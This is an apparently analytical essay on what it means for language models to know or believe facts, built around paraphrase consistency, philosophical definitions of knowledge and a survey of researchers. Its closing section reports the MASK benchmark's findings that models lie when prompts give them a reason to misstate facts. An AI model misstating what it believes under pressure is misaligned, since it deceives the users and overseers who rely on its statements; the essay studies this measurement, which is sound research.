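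A capacity that depends on one string of words can still be broad. Some people can tell how many days June has only by reciting "Thirty days hath September". They still know that it has thirty, because they can start the rhyme themselves however the question is worded, and then use the answer. A model that restated every question in its one successful phrasing before answering would be in a similar position. Faghih and colleagues tried something like this by having models write paraphrases first. The models gave more correct answers, though some of the extra ones were probably guesses. A model that answers immediately can't restate the other nine questions in the phrasing that works, so it relies on the user happening to choose that phrasing.

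The original Solvang model has a better claim to knowledge than this one-phrasing model if it also correctly answers new questions containing "born" and can use the answer, for example to tell a family historian which town's church records to search. If it can only answer "Ribe" to six exact strings of words, it is like the child, but with six memorized replies instead of one.

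## How much accuracy and coherence knowledge and belief require

A model that can produce "Ribe" only in reply to six exact phrasings gets too little right to know where Solvang was born. It is harder to say how much more would be enough. Fierro and colleagues ask whether a model has to state a fact correctly under every paraphrase to know it, and whether it also has to get related facts right. They take five definitions of knowledge from philosophers and turn each into conditions that apply to language models.

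### Five definitions and their conditions

In their basic sense of belief, a model M believes a claim p if it gives p high confidence compared with the alternatives, such as other towns. They also define a stronger state, belief⁺, which has three conditions:

1. M believes p.
2. M believes every claim q that follows from p.
3. M believes no claim q that implies that p is false.

Philosophers call a requirement like condition 2 closure, because the consequences of what someone believes never fall outside her beliefs.

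| Definition | M knows p if and only if | A fact stated correctly under only some phrasings |
|---|---|---|
| tb-knowledge (true belief), after Crispin Sartwell | p is true and M believes⁺ p | Not known if M names another town, or if its confidence drops under some phrasings |
| j-knowledge (justified), after Robert Nozick | p is true, M believes p, and M or its inference is partly interpretable, which counts as justification | Can be known, since nothing requires success under other phrasings |
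| g-knowledge (one of a kind), after Timothy Williamson | M includes p in its "knowledge bank" | Known if the bank holds it, and on the loosest reading M knows whatever it outputs |
| v-knowledge (virtue), after Linda Zagzebski | p is true, M believes p, and only truthfulness motivates the cause of the belief | Depends on what caused the right answers, not on how many there are |
| p-knowledge (prediction), after J. L. Austin | M probably tb-knows p, and probably tb-knows the relevant claims that come with believing p | Can be known if failures are rare |

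Closure covers paraphrases as well as further facts, because a reworded claim follows from the original. The basic sense of belief doesn't specify which phrasing a tester should use to measure confidence. Confidence can also change with other parts of the prompt. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that irrelevant evidence lowered models' confidence and accuracy, so a model could believe a claim in this sense until irrelevant evidence is added to the prompt.

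Fierro and colleagues used the definitions to test whether Llama-3 8B knows that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and that they lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model fails condition 3 and does not tb-know the claim. It does j-know the claim, because it could explain step by step why platypuses are mammals. It also p-knows it, since "mammals do not lay eggs" is true of nearly all mammals and rarely leads to a false prediction.

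The tb-knowledge verdict seems too harsh. Someone who says that mammals don't lay eggs usually means that they generally don't, which is consistent with the model's longer explanation naming the platypus's group as mammals that lay eggs. The answers "Ribe" and "Kolding" contradict each other more clearly, because a person can be born in only one town.

### How closely the definitions follow the philosophers

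Fierro and colleagues call all five definitions standard, but no analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*. Sartwell's is a minority view, which *Is mere true belief knowledge?* (2002) describes as a challenge to one of the most deeply entrenched tenets in the field. Belief⁺ also demands more than the passage from Sartwell that Fierro and colleagues quote. He says that nobody can believe Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, without any related beliefs, whereas condition 2 requires all the consequences.

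The second definition doesn't fit Nozick's theory well, because he replaced justification with sensitivity and adherence. Fierro and colleagues describe Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper as a challenge to Nozick's definition, but Nozick published his theory 18 years later. *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* recounts the textbook story, in which Gettier challenged the traditional view that knowledge is justified true belief.

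Williamson holds that knowledge can't be broken down into belief plus other ingredients. This doesn't imply that someone can know a falsehood, but the "knowledge bank" definition doesn't require truth. For Zagzebski, a person knows something only if she reaches the truth because of her virtue. In one of her examples, a judge follows an impeccable procedure but convicts the wrong man on fabricated evidence. Someone secretly swaps that man for the real killer, so the judge sentences the right person by accident. The definition for models requires only a true belief with a truthful motive, which this judge would have.

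The quotation from Austin is about trusting other people's testimony and does not mention prediction. Fierro and colleagues intend the definition named after him to cover only relevant consequences, but it uses tb-knowledge, which covers all of them. These misreadings don't make the conditions useless, but rejecting one of the five definitions doesn't necessarily mean rejecting the view of the person it is named after.

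### A survey of philosophers and computer scientists

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, of whom about 53 identified as philosophers and 38 as computer scientists. The respondents read a short story in which a scientist uses forensic and DNA analysis to establish that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*. They then rated five statements about what it is to know this, one for each definition, from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). In the table, ratings of 1 and 2 count as disagreement, and ratings of 4 and 5 count as agreement.

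| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| One of a kind | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Prediction | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

Twenty-two percent of philosophers and 7 percent of computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things, though the question covered animals as well as machines. When asked whether language models have knowledge now, 11 percent of philosophers said yes and 54 percent said no. Computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 34 percent saying yes and 31 percent saying no. When asked whether models could have knowledge in theory, 24 percent of philosophers said yes and 33 percent said no, while 55 percent of computer scientists said yes and 21 percent said no.

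Fierro and colleagues conclude that models have the potential to know in some sense. But only about 37 percent of the philosophers and computer scientists they surveyed, weighted by group size, said that models can know things even in theory. Both groups were also divided on whether knowledge should have the same definition for humans and non-humans. Among philosophers, 30 percent wanted the same definition and 33 percent wanted different ones, while the figures for computer scientists were 34 and 44 percent.

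The sample is small and self-selected, since the team recruited volunteers through mailing lists, research groups and personal contacts. Even random samples of this size would have margins of error of about 13 percentage points for philosophers and 16 for computer scientists. The views on current models also date from 2024.

The wording of the statements causes further problems. To keep the survey short, the team left closure out of the true-belief statement, so respondents did not vote on tb-knowledge as the paper defines it. The team also suspects that the word "useful" in the statement about prediction misled some respondents. The story concerned a discovery about *Hamlet*, and no question described a model whose answer changes with the wording. The survey therefore shows which general ideas of knowledge respondents found attractive, but not how many right answers they would require for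 knowledge.

### One phrasing, most phrasings or all of them

Testers must decide how many phrasings of a question a model has to answer correctly to count as knowing the fact. The usual choices are at least one, most or all.

*Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) counts a model as having mastered a piece of knowledge if it correctly answers the corresponding question, which comes close to requiring only one success. The best argument for this rule is that successes are more informative than failures, because a guess at an obscure fact is rarely right, whereas a model can fail for many reasons even if it has the fact. Yu and colleagues similarly suggest that a model that answers a question correctly but fails on a paraphrase may have the fact but be unable to state it consistently. The rule fails when guessing is easy. If a tester asked in ten phrasings whether Solvang was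 born in Ribe, a model that answered yes or no at random each time would have a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being right at least once.

Requiring success under most phrasings allows for an occasional slip and makes it hard to pass by an occasional lucky guess. If outcomes were independent, a model with a 90 percent chance of success under each of ten phrasings would get at least six right 99.8 percent of the time, and a model with a 10 percent chance would almost never do so. Requiring success under every phrasing would fail the first model about 65 percent of the time, and requiring success under at least one would pass the second model equally often. But the verdict under the majority rule depends on which phrasings the tester chooses. The Solvang model passes with six out of ten, but if the tester added two more questions with the noun "birth" and the model got both wrong, its score would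 be six out of twelve and it would fail.

The strictest rule requires a right answer under every phrasing. Someone who understands two paraphrases can see that they ask the same thing, so if she knows the answer to one, she knows the answer to the other. The rule also suits users, who can't tell in advance which wordings will get a right answer. Gekhman and colleagues define perfect knowledge similarly, requiring a model to score every correct answer above every plausible wrong one under every paraphrase.

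Few believers could pass the strict rule for long, because even a historian who knew Solvang's birthplace would occasionally misspeak. One faulty paraphrase could also make a model fail. Xu and colleagues, who had a model write paraphrases for training, told it to keep the same truth conditions and add no new sub-questions. A tester who uses the strict rule must be at least that careful.

A graded measure needs no cutoff. Suppose the Solvang model scores "Ribe" above every wrong town under six phrasings, and above half of the wrong towns under the other four. On Gekhman and colleagues' definition, its degree of knowledge is (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 10, or 0.8, although it lacks perfect knowledge. The average still depends on which phrasings the tester includes.

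Of the three rules, requiring most answers to be right is the best single test when the phrasings are ordinary and varied, but passing it does not prove that the model knows the fact. A model that always guessed Ribe from Solvang's surname would pass under all three rules, and none of them distinguishes a wrong answer from an abstention.

### Whether related facts must be right too

Fierro and colleagues ask whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami. Playing for Inter Miami doesn't logically imply living in Miami, because a player could live in another city, so requiring a model to know both goes beyond closure. Researchers who edit single facts in models use similar tests. After changing the team a model names for Messi, they check whether its answers about his league and country of residence also change.

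No human meets the standard of full closure, so if tb-knowledge were the right definition of knowledge, nobody would know anything. Any claim logically implies every truth of logic, so a historian who believed⁺ that Solvang came from Ribe would have to believe every theorem of logic, however long its proof. People also miss much simpler consequences. Anyone who knows the rules of multiplication has enough information to work out that 4,087 is 61 × 67, but few people know that it isn't prime.

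Nozick rejected closure even for someone who knows that one claim follows from another. His theory has the odd result that a person can know "p and q" without knowing q, which many critics treat as a reason to reject the theory, as Wolff (1998) explains in *Philosophical Explanations*. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* (2017) defends a weaker principle, that correct inferences from known premises yield knowledge of their conclusions. It applies only to inferences people have already drawn, so it doesn't imply that they know every theorem.

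A reasonable standard for models would cover only consequences that are obvious and that the model is able to draw. A tester can check whether the model is able to draw a consequence by putting the fact in the prompt. If she tells the model that Solvang was born in Ribe and it still can't say whether he was born in Denmark, it may not know where Ribe is, and its failure isn't evidence of how well it knows his birthplace. If it concludes "Denmark" when she supplies the town but not when it has to recall it, it has a weak hold on the fact.

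Training affects how well models can use a fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught facts to two Qwen3 models, either by repeating a statement or through varied examples that included recall questions and paraphrases. The models then had to apply a fact, combine it with others or reason about a counterfactual. After training on repeated statements, they scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading, because many answers were only approximately right. With varied examples the gap was 3 to 4 points, even though the training included no worked applications. Paraphrases therefore seem to teach a model to use a fact and not just to reword it.

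A model that correctly answers paraphrases of a question may still fail related questions. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that different parameters support the same fact in different tasks. A model that fails a related question may therefore still store the fact in a form it can use to answer direct questions. The failure is weak evidence that the fact is missing from the weights, but better evidence that the model has no single belief guiding everything it does.

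### Five patterns of answers

The accounts of belief and knowledge differ most clearly when we apply them to whole patterns of replies. The five invented models below each answer the ten Solvang questions. We assume that all the phrasings are ordinary, that one method produces all of a model's replies, and that each model draws conclusions that fit the town it has named. We also assume that the perfect, Solvang and cautious models learned "Ribe" from documents about Solvang. The verdicts concern the claim that Solvang was born in Ribe, except where the table mentions Kolding.

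| Account | Perfect: 10 right | Solvang: 6 right, 2 wrong, 2 abstentions | Cautious: 6 right, 4 abstentions | Stubborn: "Kolding" 10 times | Scattered: 1 right, 9 different wrong towns | Reason for the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief as dispositions | Yes | In between | In between, closer to yes | Yes, in Kolding | No | How much of the usual pattern is present |
| Belief as credence of at least 0.9 under every phrasing | Possible | No | Possible | Possible, in Kolding | No | Replies reveal which town leads, but not by how much |
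| Belief as best interpretation | Yes | Weak case | Yes, if it is also cautious | Yes, in Kolding | No | How well the belief predicts the replies |
| Knowledge: process reliabilism | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | No | No | Of the towns named, 100, 75, 100, 0 and 10 percent are right |
| Knowledge: safety | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Whether the model could easily have named a wrong town |
| Knowledge: Nozick's tracking | Yes | No | No | No | No | Whether it would keep the true belief under other wordings |
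| Knowledge as a capacity | Yes | Plausible | Plausible | No | No | Whether it can give the right town in a wide enough range of cases |
| tb-knowledge | Possible | No | Possible | No | No | Whether it is confident in every wording and believes all the consequences |

The table leaves out j-knowledge and v-knowledge because they depend on what caused an answer, which the replies don't show. Applying Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief also requires evidence from inside the model.

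The stubborn model can believe that Solvang came from Kolding, since none of the three accounts of belief in the table requires a particular belief to be true. It can't know this, however coherent its answers become, because the claim is false and knowledge has to be true.

If an archivist then discovered that the documents were wrong and Solvang was born in Kolding, the model that kept answering "Kolding" would have had a true belief all along, although nothing in the model had changed. Whether that belief was also knowledge would depend on how the model acquired it, since repeating a lucky guess ten times doesn't make it knowledge.

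The principle of charity still requires some accuracy overall, so the stubborn model can have a false belief about Solvang only if it is right about more obvious things. The scattered model has no belief about him because no single town explains more than one of its replies.

The cautious model does better than the Solvang model by the standards of process reliabilism and safety because it never names a wrong town. Its abstentions are also easier to reconcile with a belief in Ribe than the answer "Kolding" is.

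The cautious model's abstentions may hide right answers. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) found that prompts that allow a model to reply "unsure" can suppress correct answers in which it has low confidence. A tester could repeat the four failed questions and ask for a town each time. If the model answered "Ribe" to all of them, it would have had the fact available and been too cautious. If it answered "Kolding", abstaining would have spared users wrong answers, and the tester would have reason to think that the model is somewhat sensitive to its own reliability when it abstains.

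### What the attribution is for

To predict a model, one needs a description that fits its behavior, whether its answers are true or false. The stubborn model is as easy to predict as the perfect one. Attributing a belief to a model can help predict its answers even when they look incoherent, as Smolin and Wilder argue about models that are unusually reluctant to bet. Judged by how well it predicts, "believes that Solvang came from Ribe" is a rough description of the Solvang model, and an access table predicts more of its replies.

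How accurate a model must be for someone to rely on a single answer depends on how much harm an error would do. Suppose a genealogist will save one day if the model names the right town and lose two days if it names the wrong one. Three in four of the towns the Solvang model names are right, so she gains a quarter of a day on average by following its answer (0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2). If she would lose four days to an error, she loses a quarter of a day on average. In general, if she would lose c days to an error, she should rely on the answer only if its chance of being right is above c / (1 + c), which is 67 percent in the first case and 80 percent in the second.

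She also needs to know which case she is in, and the Solvang model doesn't help, since it states "Ribe" and "Kolding" with the same assurance. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that we can assess outputs as claims to knowledge without attributing knowledge to the model, by asking whether the system's evidence supports how confidently it states them. A model that tells a customer "Your package arrives Tuesday" without access to tracking data fails this test even if the package arrives on Tuesday. By this standard, the Solvang model should hedge its right and wrong answers alike.

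"Know" is the term people use most often in epistemic evaluation, as Hannon notes in *Knowledge, Concept of*, so the standard for knowledge may naturally rise when more depends on the answer. But a genealogist who stops trusting a model because her trip has become more expensive has learned nothing new about the model. It seems simpler to say that the cost changes how much evidence she needs before acting, not whether the model knew the town. On either view, an answer must be true to count as knowledge.

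Accusing a model of lying requires evidence about what it believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that conflicts with the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends someone to accept as true. Each of their 1,500 examples includes a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate a fact, for instance in a press statement. In most cases they also ask about the fact three times without pressure, and for yes-or-no claims they add two questions about related details. If the answers to these questions conflict with one another, they record that the model has no belief and do not count its statement as a lie.

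This rule avoids wrongly counting an inconsistent model as lying, but it also affects comparisons between models. Llama-3.2 1B lied in 13.1 percent of examples, compared with 63.0 percent for Grok 2, a much stronger model from xAI. But the small model was explicitly honest in only 13.9 percent. In the remaining examples, it evaded the question, refused to answer or had no consistent belief. Models trained with more computation tended to lie more often, but the tendency was weaker when the team excluded cases where a model had no consistent belief.

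The standard requires coherence but not truth. If the stubborn model named Ribe to please a user, it would be lying on this definition, because it would be saying something it believed to be false. It would not know the statement was false, since the statement is true.

Asking the same question three times can't reveal whether the answer depends on wording. The Solvang model would answer "Ribe" three times to "In which town was Henrik Solvang born?" and seem to have a consistent belief. If the prompt that applied pressure then asked about his "town of birth" and the model answered "Kolding", the test could record an effect of the wording as a lie. Comparing the model's outputs with its internal "beliefs" would not automatically solve the problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that it is highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs.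 A simpler precaution is to ask about his "town of birth" in the same words without the pressure. If the model still answers "Kolding", the pressure didn't cause the false answer, and there is no reason to call it a lie.
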